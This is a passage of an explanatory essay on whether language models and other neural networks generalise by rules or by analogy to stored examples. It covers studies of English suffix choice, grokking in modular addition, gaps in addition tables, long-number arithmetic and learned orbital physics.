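All four versions of the models always chose *-ity* after *-able* and *-ness* after *-ish*, so they tied on these two regular endings. The token-based exemplar model did best on the variable endings. On *-ous*, it scored 0.703 against 0.657 for the best rule model, a statistically significant difference. On *-ive*, it scored 0.688 against 0.662 for the token-based rule learner, a difference that Hofmann and colleagues don't mark as significant.

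These leads are small. With 50 words per ending, the lead is about two words for *-ous* and about one for *-ive*. Even the best model's predictions differed from GPT-J's answers about three times in ten, with only two options to choose from.

The exemplar model was closer to GPT-J than the rule learner only when it counted tokens. When both models counted types, the rule learner was closer on both variable endings. The evidence therefore favours similarity to examples weighted by how often they occur, but doesn't show that exemplar models are better than rule models in general.

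### Common words and rare ones

GPT-J could still be using a rule for the regular endings and analogy for the rest, much as Pinker and Prince proposed for people. To test this, Hofmann and colleagues used real words and added six more endings, including *-less* and *-ed*. For 89.5 per cent of nearly 49,000 adjectives, GPT-J preferred the noun that was more common in the Pile. Agreement was 99.9 per cent for *-less* and lowest for *-ous*, at 78.8 per cent.

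They then took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns appears in the Pile. They measured GPT-J's confidence as the difference between the log probabilities it gave to the noun it had seen and the one it hadn't, and compared nouns that occurred up to 10 times with nouns that occurred more than 100 times. If a rule produces every noun in *-lessness*, they argue, it shouldn't matter how often GPT-J has seen a particular one. But confidence was higher for the more frequent nouns for every ending and prompt. They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these endings by rule.

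That conclusion depends on a theory of rules in which speakers don't store words that a rule can produce. But a learner could remember *carelessness* and still use a rule for an adjective it had never met, as Hofmann and colleagues mention at the start of the paper. GPT-J's training rewards it for giving common strings a high probability, so it would probably favour common nouns however it handled new ones. The frequency test used only existing words, so it shows that GPT-J memorises regular nouns. Only the nonce adjectives test new cases, and they produced a tie on the regular endings.

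The frequency effect was larger for endings whose nouns are more evenly divided between *-ity* and *-ness*, and how evenly they are divided accounted for 75 per cent of the variance in the size of the effect (*r*² = 0.75). An exemplar model predicts this pattern. If a word's neighbours all take the same suffix, they are enough to determine the answer, so memory of the word itself matters more when the neighbours take different suffixes.

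However, Hofmann and colleagues measured the increase in confidence as a percentage. If frequent exposure adds 2 units of confidence to every noun, a rare noun in *-lessness* that starts at 8 units gains 25 per cent, while a rare noun in *-iveness* that starts at 2 gains 100 per cent. A learner with a firm rule for one ending, a weak rule for the other and the same memory for both would then show the same slope. Reporting the increases in absolute terms would help separate the two explanations.

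GPT-J's mistakes are better evidence against a strict rule. With one prompt, it preferred *turgeishity* and *prienishity*, although no noun in the Pile ends in *-ishity*. In the 2024 version, Hofmann and colleagues suggest that GPT-J was partly influenced by the earlier part of the word, which a rule about *-ish* would ignore. But these were 2 answers out of 600, and the exemplar model didn't predict them either.

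### Comparing GPT-J with people

Hofmann and colleagues also asked 22 native English speakers to choose between the two nouns for the same nonce adjectives. They took the majority choice for each word as the human answer and measured how often each model agreed with it.

The type-based exemplar model matched people best, scoring 0.76 on *-ive* and 0.64 on *-ous*, followed by the type-based rule learner at 0.72 and 0.56. GPT-J scored 0.632 and 0.503, and GPT-4, a much larger and newer model, scored 0.44 and 0.40. Hofmann and colleagues' explanation is that people count types when they form a new noun, so *manipulativeness* counts once however often they have read it, while language models count tokens, meaning every occurrence.

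A second comparison used 2,835 rare English words. In an older survey, people had rated words with recognisable parts as more familiar than other words. *Precancellation*, for example, seems familiar even to people who have hardly ever seen it. GPT-J gave words with recognisable parts slightly lower probabilities than the others, and its probabilities closely followed word frequency. This fits the idea that GPT-J relies on how often words occur, though a word's probability is only a rough measure of how familiar it seems.

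The human answers on the variable endings are an unreliable standard, however. Each speaker judged half of the words, so every majority comes from 11 people, and they hardly agreed. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, Hofmann and colleagues report 0.096 for *-ive* and 0.054 for *-ous*, compared with 0.899 for *-ish*. A different 11 people might have given the opposite majority for many of the words.

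The speakers chose *-ity* for most adjectives in *-ous*, although the Pile contains 2,450 different nouns in *-ousness* and only 1,372 with *-ity*. This is also hard to reconcile with the claim that people count types. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that some people may treat *-osity* as a single ending, and that their highly educated volunteers may use different words from the writers of web text.

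The decline from GPT-J to GPT-4 is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed from OpenAI, so they asked GPT-4 directly which noun it preferred, which changed the method along with the model. GPT-4 matched on 22 and 20 out of 50, and random guessing would often score that low.

It is also unclear whether GPT-4 works like the token-based exemplar model. That model predicted 80 per cent of GPT-4's choices for adjectives ending in *-ous*, compared with 76 per cent for the best rule model. For adjectives ending in *-ive*, it predicted exactly half of GPT-4's choices, which is chance level.

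### Other explanations

Fitting rival models to the same training text is a good way to compare two theories, but it only shows which of the two models is better. The reply that used Skousen's model had already shown how much the result depends on which exemplar model is tested. Rule learners also vary. The Minimal Generalization Learner uses only its highest-confidence rule, whereas another learner might combine several rules, giving more weight to those based on common words. Such a learner might predict *pepulativeness* too.

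Both fitted models also lack information that GPT-J has. They use only the sounds of words, while GPT-J has learned from the contexts in which words appear and can use similarities in meaning. GPT-J also processes each word as a sequence of fragments, and how it splits a nonce word might affect which ending it chooses. Any of these differences could explain the three choices in ten that the best model got wrong.

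*MORFES* (2026), a benchmark for Modern Greek, cites earlier evidence of a known weakness that nonce words also have, which is that language models sometimes respond to them with the inflected form of a common real word. Hofmann and colleagues gave GPT-J only two nouns to choose from, so it couldn't make that substitution. But it could still have treated *pepulative* as something like a misspelling of *manipulative*. It would then give the answer the exemplar model predicts, but that answer would be weaker evidence of how GPT-J forms new words.

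### Does the result hold for newer models?

Others have drawn much broader conclusions from these results. The University of Oxford titled its press release *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’*, although most of the experiments used GPT-J. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) discusses the *friquish* example, then describes the fundamental computation of a transformer as matching patterns by analogy. Results from one old model and one pair of endings can't support a claim that broad. Li and Webb's small transformers, for example, learned to represent a pattern separately from its symbols when their training data were varied enough.

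Nobody seems to have published a direct replication on a model from 2025 or 2026. A replication would need a model with public training text, which rules out most commercial models but not the OLMo family.

The closest recent study is about the choice between *a* and *an*, which depends on the first sound of the next word. Spelling usually indicates that sound, but there are exceptions, such as *an hour* and *a university*. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined small versions of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3. A language model represents each word or fragment as a list of numbers, called its embedding. Kim and Lee trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of words whose spelling and sound agree, then tested it on the exceptions. Across the three models, it got 129 out of 132 right. The embeddings therefore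 contain information about sound, and nearly all the information that the classifier could use lay along a single direction.

To see whether the models use this direction, Kim and Lee made 500 artificial embeddings that resembled those of real words. They varied each embedding only along that direction and asked the models to translate a Chinese sentence containing it. As the value moved from typical of consonants to typical of vowels, the models' average preference shifted from *a* to *an*.

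The artificial words were new to the models, and one feature was enough to change their answer. That is close to rule-based generalisation, although Kim and Lee don't claim that the models contain a symbolic rule. As with the daxes, an exemplar model that relied on one feature would do the same. The result is compatible with analogy for *-ive* and *-ous* because *a* and *an* hardly vary.

How language models learn from a prompt is also evidence against the claim that they count tokens. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025) gave GPT-4o the experiment with nine invented nouns that Schuler, Yang and Newport had used with children. With five regular nouns and four exceptions, GPT-4o used the regular ending on 41.7 per cent of test trials. With three regular nouns and six exceptions, it did so on only 5 per cent. The regular nouns were the most common ones, so even in the second version 29 of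 the 49 plurals had the regular ending. A learner that counted tokens should have kept using it. Adults did, at 51.7 per cent, while children's use of it fell from 91.7 to 16.9 per cent.

Here GPT-4o's behaviour changed with the number of types, as the children's did, while the adults seem to have relied more on the number of tokens. Chan and colleagues' small transformers likewise gave little weight to repeated examples in a prompt. The reliance on tokens that Hofmann and colleagues found may therefore be specific to what models learn in their weights.

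Other recent tests also find that people and models differ, but models are not always more cautious. *Character-aware Transformers Learn an Irregular Morphological Pattern Yet None Generalize Like Humans* (2026) trained five kinds of transformer on Spanish verbs. The models did poorly on whichever class of verbs was rarer in training, even when it was the regular class. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), models did consistently worse on passive sentences than on active ones, while people had no difficulty with a generalisation based purely on form. Both results suggest that models stay closer to their training examples than people do.

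*Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) provides contrary evidence. It tested nonce words in constructions that people stretch to fit new words, and in others that people learn to avoid, such as putting *asleep* before a noun. According to its subtitle, models "coerce, but do not preempt", meaning that they extend patterns to new words but don't learn from competing forms when not to. A learner that stayed close to its examples would be unlikely to overgeneralise in this way.

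## Learning to add

Every addition has exactly one right answer, which a known rule produces, whereas nobody can say for certain whether *cormasivity* or *cormasiveness* is correct. Researchers can therefore hold out any sums they choose and mark a learner's answers without a panel of judges.

Much of this research uses addition modulo a prime number, which works like a clock face. If the prime is 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and start again at 0, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. There are only 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, so a researcher can train a network on some of them and test it on all the rest.

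### Grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables of this kind for addition, division and other operations. Each number was an arbitrary symbol with no digits, so nothing in the symbols showed that 41 is closer to 42 than to 90. The network could learn how the numbers were related only from the equations in its training set.

Their most striking example was division modulo 97, with half of the equations used for training. The network got nearly all of these right in under 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until 100,000 steps and needed close to a million to become almost perfect. If they had stopped training at 50,000 steps, the network would have appeared able only to memorise. Power and colleagues named this delayed generalisation grokking.

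The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network saw. When networks learning to combine permutations trained on 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing another 1 per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent but hardly changed the time needed to fit the training set. With larger training sets, accuracy on seen and unseen equations rose roughly together. For one operation, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks never generalised within the allotted training, even with 95 per cent of the table.

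### Adding with angles

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, and its accuracy on the remaining pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training set).

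The network first turns each number into an angle. For a whole number *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *w<sub>k</sub>a*, where *w<sub>k</sub>* = 2π*k*/113. Adding 113 to *a* turns the angle through exactly *k* full circles, so it ends up in the same place, just as addition modulo 113 requires. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle, and its middle layers combine them using two identities from school trigonometry. If θ is the angle for *a* and φ the angle for *b*, then θ + φ is the angle for their sum, and

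$$\cos(\theta+\varphi) = \cos\theta\,\cos\varphi - \sin\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

$$\sin(\theta+\varphi) = \sin\theta\,\cos\varphi + \cos\theta\,\sin\varphi$$

The last layer then gives every possible answer *c* a score of roughly

$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

where α<sub>k</sub> is the weight on each frequency. Every cosine equals 1 when *c* is the right answer. A single frequency would barely separate that answer from some of the others. With *k* = 14, for instance, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998.

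The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they all have a weight of 1, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, which are off by 16, score 2.59. An answer that is off by one scores −1.97, so being close on the number line does not raise an answer's score.

To test whether the network uses the waves found in its weights, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of its computation and measured the loss, which is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70 per cent.

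They also identified ten directions in the activity of the network's hidden neurons, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Deleting them raised it from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that results from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

Similar measurements on earlier versions of the network showed how it learned to add. For the first 1,400 epochs, it memorised the training examples. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, it built the trigonometric algorithm, but its accuracy on unseen sums hardly improved. That accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training, removed what the network had memorised. Testing only its answers would therefore have missed most of the period in which it was learning the rule.

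*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) suggests that only two kinds of circuit matter for the loss on this task, one that memorises and one that generalises. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes later experiments in which different training settings led to different generalising circuits for the same sums.

### Removing a block of neighbouring sums

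Power and Nanda held out sums at random, so most of the held-out sums had close neighbours in the training set. Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, instead removed whole blocks of neighbouring sums from the training set. They reasoned that a learner with the rule for addition shouldn't need the neighbours, while one that relies on similar cases should fail in the middle of the gap.

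In the basic experiment, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, leaving out the 441 sums in which both numbers were from 40 to 60. The model got the held-out sums near the edge of this block right and those in the middle wrong. It made no errors when they instead removed 30 per cent of all sums at random, so a lack of data did not explain the failure. When they shrank the block to about half its width, the errors in the middle disappeared. They found a similar pattern in four other tasks, including a word problem about the heads and legs of chickens and rabbits.

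The table compares four learners, all of them now old.

| Learner | Task | Sums held out at random | Sums held out as a block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | addition, numbers up to 99 | 100% | right near the edges, wrong in the middle |
| Llama-2-7B, trained from scratch | addition in base 9, numbers up to 99 | 92% | 30.2% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | addition in base 9, numbers up to 699 | 99.98% | 97.5% |
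| One-layer transformer, trained from scratch | addition modulo 59 | 100% | holes in the block |

Hu and colleagues conclude that transformers do arithmetic by relying on similar cases. They count GPT-3.5 as an example because its errors clustered inside the block. But that block contained almost a fifth of all the sums, and at its centre, either number had to change by 150 to reach a sum outside it. A learner that depended on close neighbours would be very unlikely to get 97.5 per cent right, as GPT-3.5 did.

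Llama-2-7B is also a mixed case. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained version on base-9 addition, its errors lay along diagonals both inside and outside the block, with no clear hole. The hole came back when they replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I. They infer that pretraining gave the model tendencies that suit ordinary digits rather than a general ability to learn rules.

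None of these learners can be an exemplar model in the standard sense. Suppose the generalised context model has stored every sum except 50 + 50 and weights both numbers equally. The closest stored pairs that add up to 100 are 49 + 51 and 51 + 49, at a distance of 2. But 49 + 50 and 50 + 51 are only 1 away, so the model rates 99 and 101 as more likely than the right answer. It would make this mistake on almost any isolated gap in the addition table, but GPT-2 filled such gaps perfectly. Hu and colleagues use "case-based" more loosely, to mean that removing nearby cases from training lowers accuracy.

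It is also doubtful that "nearby" applies to the networks that learned addition modulo 59, because their numbers are arbitrary symbols. If we double every number modulo 59, the addition table still holds, but the numbers in the block are now two apart, and nothing in the network's training data distinguishes the two numberings. The block removes every sum in which both numbers come from one set of 17 symbols, so the test is more like holding out the green circle than removing neighbours. Even so, a network that used only the trigonometric algorithm would have no hole, so these networks were not relying on that algorithm alone.

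### Spelling out the steps

Hu and colleagues next trained GPT-2 to write out its working column by column before answering, a format known as a scratchpad. This greatly improved its accuracy on the larger blocks and changed which sums it got wrong. With the same block held out, the model could add 42 and 43 but not 47 and 48. The first sum needs 4 + 4 in the tens column, a step that appeared often in the units column during training, but the second needs 4 + 4 + 1, which appeared nowhere in training.

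The researchers see this as reciting memorised steps. By their definition, though, a learner is following a rule if it needs only a finite set of basic facts that a reasonable training set can cover. Adding two-digit numbers in columns takes at most 300 such facts, 100 for the units and 200 for the tens with and without a carry. GPT-2 with a scratchpad comes close to meeting that definition, but it couldn't work out 4 + 4 + 1 from 4 + 4 and the carrying it had seen in other sums.

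Finally, they spelled out the rule by putting a short program for column addition in the prompt, and trained models to quote each line before carrying it out. The training examples used numbers of up to five digits. Llama-2-7B then got 91.1 per cent of nine-digit sums right, compared with less than 40 per cent with a scratchpad. GPT-3.5 needed only 100 training examples to exceed 95 per cent on twelve-digit sums. The remaining errors were mostly slips in simple operations, such as deleting two digits from a list instead of one.

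Removing the program from the prompt hardly affected GPT-3.5's performance as long as the model still quoted the relevant line at each step. Removing the quotations hurt performance most. Without any fine-tuning, worked examples in this style helped GPT-3.5 less than plain answers did on ordinary addition, but more on base-9 addition, which it could hardly do unaided.

### Memorising first or generalising first

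In grokking, the network memorises first and generalises much later. Lee and No (2026) show in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* that this order can depend on the amount of data. Their transformers compared two strings of five DNA letters and filled in a six-by-six table of scores by a fixed rule. The researchers also attached four random bits to each table, and a network could learn these bits only by memorising them.

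With few examples, the networks learned the tables and the bits at a similar pace and did badly on new tables. With more examples, they learned the tables much earlier than the bits, and their accuracy on new tables started to rise while they were still memorising.

However, more data didn't always make learning faster. The networks needed the fewest training steps to reach high accuracy on new tables when they had an intermediate number of examples, and larger training sets slowed them down. In three-digit multiplication, extra examples sped up learning at first and then made little difference.

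To investigate the slowdown, So and colleagues used cellular automata, rows of zeros and ones in which a fixed rule determines each cell's next state. Under Rule 90, a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1. If the row is random, knowing one neighbour doesn't help predict the result.

Knowing a cell's left neighbour helps predict the cell's next value if the row is unbalanced. In a row with 14 ones among its 20 cells, a cell has a 14/19 (74 per cent) chance of becoming 1 if its left neighbour is 0, but only a 6/19 (32 per cent) chance if that neighbour is 1.

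Networks trained on rows with 13 to 15 ones learned Rule 90 in far fewer steps than networks trained on random rows, at least with larger training sets. Both groups took the same test on random rows. Small random samples have slight imbalances of this kind by chance, and these shrink as the sample grows, which would explain why more data slows learning. So and colleagues tested this explanation only on the automaton, not on the DNA tables.

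Here an unreliable clue helped networks find the exact rule, but in the dax test the correlation between shape and name led them away from the colour rule. One difference is that the automaton's clue comes from a neighbour that its rule depends on, while the colour rule does not depend on shape.

Diffusion models, which generate pictures by gradually removing noise, can also generalise before they memorise. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (Favero, 2025) describes their training as a race between memorisation and generalisation. The models first learn to assemble new pictures from familiar parts, and only later begin to memorise the training pictures. Longer training can therefore make a diffusion model memorise more, whereas it made the networks of Power and colleagues memorise less.

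The type of model doesn't determine the order, though. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking in a diffusion model trained on pictures of modular sums. That model, too, adds numbers using trigonometric identities.

### Plus and quus

In a 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57, and asked what makes it true that this person means addition by "plus". Every sum they have done is also consistent with their meaning "quus", which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise.

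Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply this argument to language models. Data always leave unseen cases open, and a benchmark of unusual sums only adds more completed sums. They conclude that no score on such a benchmark can establish that a model has the rule for addition.

The argument applies equally to people, who have also done only a finite number of sums. Kripke's answer was that speakers keep correcting one another, but Barman and colleagues point out that a model tested on a benchmark is compared only with a fixed record of past judgments. The argument has less force against the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, because addition modulo 113 has only 12,769 cases and they could check every one.

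Barman and colleagues propose testing ordinary addition on increasingly long numbers. They expect accuracy to fall gradually if a learner has the rule. If it has only picked up regularities in its training data, they expect accuracy to collapse as soon as those regularities no longer apply.

Small models fine-tuned on addition failed on numbers longer than those they were trained on. Llama-3.2-1B, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94.4 per cent of sums in that range right but only 0.1 per cent of those with 16 or 17 digits. If it had made errors at a constant rate per digit, it would still have scored above 85 per cent on the longer sums.

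Part of the difficulty is lining up the columns. Qwen3-0.6B, trained on numbers of up to 20 digits, scored zero on numbers one or two digits longer. When the researchers gave it explicit information about each digit's column, but none about how to add or carry, it scored 72.9 per cent on these and 34.2 per cent on numbers three or four digits longer.

Barman and colleagues also gave larger models a rule for column addition in the prompt and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90 per cent with 5 digits to 39 per cent with 35, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82 per cent to zero. If the models had made errors at a constant rate per digit, their accuracy with 35 digits would have been 48 and 25 per cent respectively. Qwen's decline is therefore fairly close to what we would expect from a model following the rule, while Llama's is much steeper.

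But Qwen wasn't following the rule it had been given. Its carries were right only about half the time, no better than chance. For example, it correctly added 55,900 and 40,560 to get 96,460, although its written working led to 100,000. Of its 594 correct sums across all lengths, only 28 matched the result of its written working. It must have reached most of these answers some other way, so a correct answer is poor evidence that a model used the rule shown in its working.

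A model can also have the right rule but get the arithmetic wrong. In another test, models wrote a formula for a school word problem and then applied it to a new problem with the same structure. When the new problem used numbers of up to 13 digits, Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy dropped from 59.3 to 2.3 per cent, although it still wrote the right formula for more than 85 per cent of the original problems. Qwen3-32B's dropped from 86.9 to 43.5 per cent. These models often had the right formula, so their wrong answers don't show that they lacked the abstract rule.

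These results don't cover the strongest current systems. Barman and colleagues tested only models with freely available weights, and they switched off the mode in which Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers. The models also had no calculator or other tools, and the researchers acknowledge that tools or closer supervision of the intermediate steps might extend the range further.

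## Predicting how objects move

Researchers who simulate physical motion know the rule behind their data as exactly as they know the rule for addition, but more than one rule can predict the same motion. Johannes Kepler worked out in the seventeenth century that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the two bodies:

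$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub> are their masses, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Kepler's ellipses predict where planets will be. Newton's law does so too, but it also gives the forces and covers motions that aren't orbits.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict positions would learn Newton's law. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. Each system was represented by a list of the positions of its sun and planets, recorded every week or every six months, and the transformer had to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variance.

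### The inductive bias probe

Accuracy like this doesn't reveal which rule the model used, so Vafa and colleagues ran a test they call an inductive bias probe. They fine-tuned the model on small datasets for new tasks and looked at how it extrapolated. If the model already represents motion as Newton did, a few examples of a Newtonian quantity should be enough for it to predict that quantity in other cases.

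The probe is easiest to follow in a simpler task they also used, in which a counter moves along a line of five positions. The counter starts at position 1 and at each step goes right, goes left or stays put. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The current position is the state, meaning the information that determines what can happen next.

The researchers give each position a random label of 0 or 1, fine-tune the model on a few labelled sequences, and record its answers for other sequences. They repeat this with new random labels. A small dataset may leave some positions unlabelled, so no single set of answers is right. But a model that generalises by position should give the two sequences above the same answer every time.

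Two measures capture this. Let *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) be the model's answer for sequence *x* after fine-tuning on dataset *D*, and let φ(*x*) be the state that *x* leads to. Then

$$\text{R-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) = m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) = \phi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = P\big(m_D(x) \neq m_D(x') \,\big|\, \phi(x) \neq \phi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures how often two inputs in the same state get the same answer, and D-IB measures how often two inputs in different states get different answers. Both are needed because a model that always answers 1 does perfectly on the first and fails completely on the second. Since random labels often coincide, even a perfect learner would give two different positions the same answer about half the time. The published scores use a scale from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one.

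On the line of five positions, a transformer that always predicted legal moves scored only 0.48 and 0.68. An LSTM, an older kind of network that carries a running summary of the sequence, scored 0.78 and 0.92. In the board game Othello, a transformer trained on 20 million games scored 0.70 and 0.62, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training therefore made the transformer no better at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling different boards apart.

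Vafa and colleagues found part of what the Othello models had learned instead. The models tended to treat different boards as the same if they allowed the same next moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to reproduce the board, it often got pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. This is a sensible abstraction for predicting moves, although it isn't the one the researchers were looking for.

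A more common method is to train a simple classifier to read the state from a network's internal activity, as Kim and Lee did with the sounds of words. But many quantities may be readable at once, and the classifier can't show which the network uses. The result can also depend on how the researcher represents the state. In Othello, a classifier's accuracy depends on whether it labels pieces by colour or by whether they belong to the current player or the opponent. The inductive bias probe avoids this problem because it only requires knowing whether two inputs share a state. But its result depends on the fine-tuning procedure as well as the model, and unlike the study of modular addition, it doesn't identify an algorithm.

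### Accurate orbits and wrong forces

For orbits, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses of the bodies. These vary continuously, so two orbits hardly ever share exactly the same state. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured how well the model's answer for one orbit predicted its answer for another, across 100 small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the state. They compared the results with those of a reference learner given the true state as input. The model often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar states.

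They then fine-tuned the model on 1 per cent of the true force vectors for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the size of the force in 10,000 solar systems, and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. The reference learner's predictions gave the correct law every time.

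Three of the five formulas leave out distance. One makes the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*<sub>1</sub>)), which always varies by less than a factor of two, whereas doubling the distance should cut the force to a quarter. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model extrapolates as if it had a different law for each sample. But symbolic regression returns a formula even when the data follow no law, so the five odd formulas may only mean that the predictions were erratic.

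### Could the model express a force?

The model had only ever produced positions, so it may have been unable to express a force, whatever it had learned about motion. This can't be the whole explanation, because the model also did badly on the 100 datasets of other simple functions of the state. But the size of the force is a particularly hard test, because it depends on the planet's own mass, which barely affects the planet's path. The model also had to infer the masses, which the reference learner was given.

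Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more basic problem in how the model receives positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each treated as a separate symbol. At the start of training, neighbouring bins are as unrelated as any other two, so the network has to learn which ones are close together. In the trained model, the best linear fit from its representations of the bins to the true coordinates explained only about 86 per cent of the variance. Points on a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds. A network that can't measure distance accurately will have difficulty computing a force that depends on distance.

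More data improves this map, but more bins make it worse. In small experiments with a point moving back and forth along a line, the unexplained share of the variance was roughly

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.52\, D^{-1.15}\, V^{1.33}$$

where *D* is the number of training positions and *V* the number of bins. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

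Liu and colleagues next gave their transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first this made long predictions worse, because small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors, and the version with ordinary numbers then beat the one with bins at every amount of data they tried.

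Newton's law still didn't appear. When the network could use the last 100 positions, simple readings of its internal activity recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an *R*² of about 0.998, and the force with about 0.9. The network seemed to fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, as Kepler might have. When the researchers restricted it to the last two positions, the *R*² for the force rose to about 0.999 and the *R*² for the features of the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

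Two positions are enough for Newton's method because, for a short time step Δ*t*,

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}_t\,\Delta t^2$$

where **r** is the planet's position and **a** its acceleration. The first two terms continue the last step in a straight line. Only the acceleration is left to work out, and it is proportional to the force. Restricting the network to two positions therefore comes close to making it compute the force, since it has too little information to fit an ellipse reliably.

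This is a weaker reply to Vafa's team than it first appears. Liu and colleagues read the force from the networks' internal activity, a method the inductive bias probe was meant to improve on, and did not test whether the networks could learn forces from a few examples. Their simulation was also simpler, because the sun always had the same mass and sat at the centre, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. The network with the longer memory predicted positions more accurately, so training for accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer Newton's method.

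Their results change what Vafa's findings show about whether a network learns rules or copies examples. A network that lacks Newton's law could be copying stored orbits, but it could also be fitting ellipses. "Planets move in ellipses" is as compact and abstract a rule as the law of gravity, so failing a test for Newton's law doesn't show that a network has learned no abstract rule.

### Learning forces from 25 examples

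A second reply keeps the 7,000 bins and tests the models by fine-tuning. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, trained transformers of about the same size as Vafa's on 100,000 simulated orbits. In one version, they gave positions relative to the star and added a second training task. The network had to use how far a planet moved in one step to predict how its internal representation of that planet would change. The extra task used no information about forces or masses.

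An extra task like this might help because, according to *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), ordinary next-token training gives transformers no incentive to compress the past into a compact state that changes by consistent rules.

The proposed remedy is to train the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next token. That would also fit the result for the line of five positions, where the LSTM, which has to summarise the past, did better than the transformer.

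Christou and colleagues then fine-tuned each network on 25 force vectors per orbit and tested it on 424 others. They scored direction, which doesn't depend on the planet's mass, by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, where 1 is perfect and 0 means a right angle. Averaged over 16 cases, the plain transformer scored 0.337 and the altered one 0.544. Without further fine-tuning, they scored 0.308 and 0.508 on more elongated orbits, and 0.271 and 0.413 on orbits around a star of twice the mass.

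The gain is partial and comes from a single pretraining run. If every force arrow were off by the same angle, a cosine of 0.544 would mean an error of about 57 degrees, on a task where the correct direction is always towards the star. Predicting positions more accurately also didn't guarantee that a network learned forces more accurately. The network that predicted positions best had less than half the average position error of the one that learned forces best.

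### Copying the nearest video

The orbit models receive coordinates, but a video model has to work out positions and speeds from pixels. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of coloured balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell in an arc. Each model received the first three frames, which are enough to work out a ball's speed, and generated the rest. Software then measured the balls' speeds in the generated video.

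For a ball rolling at constant speed, the best-trained model had an average speed error of 0.012 within the training range, barely above the 0.010 that the software produced on real simulator videos. For speeds and sizes outside the range, the error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model trained on 30,000, 300,000 and 3 million videos had errors of 0.433, 0.328 and 0.358 respectively.

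Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1.0 to 1.25) and fast ones (3.75 to 4.0). When given a ball of medium speed, the model tended to speed it up or slow it down until it resembled the balls in the training videos. When the researchers narrowed the gap between the two speed ranges, the model handled most of the missing speeds correctly. Similarly, GPT-2 filled in a small block of missing sums but not a large one.

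In another experiment, the training balls moved at speeds from 2.5 to 4.0 and the test balls moved more slowly. A model trained only on balls moving right made the slow balls go too fast. When training also included mirror images of the videos, slow balls moving right sometimes turned round and went left. Kang and colleagues call this behaviour "case-based", the term that Hu and colleagues used for arithmetic.

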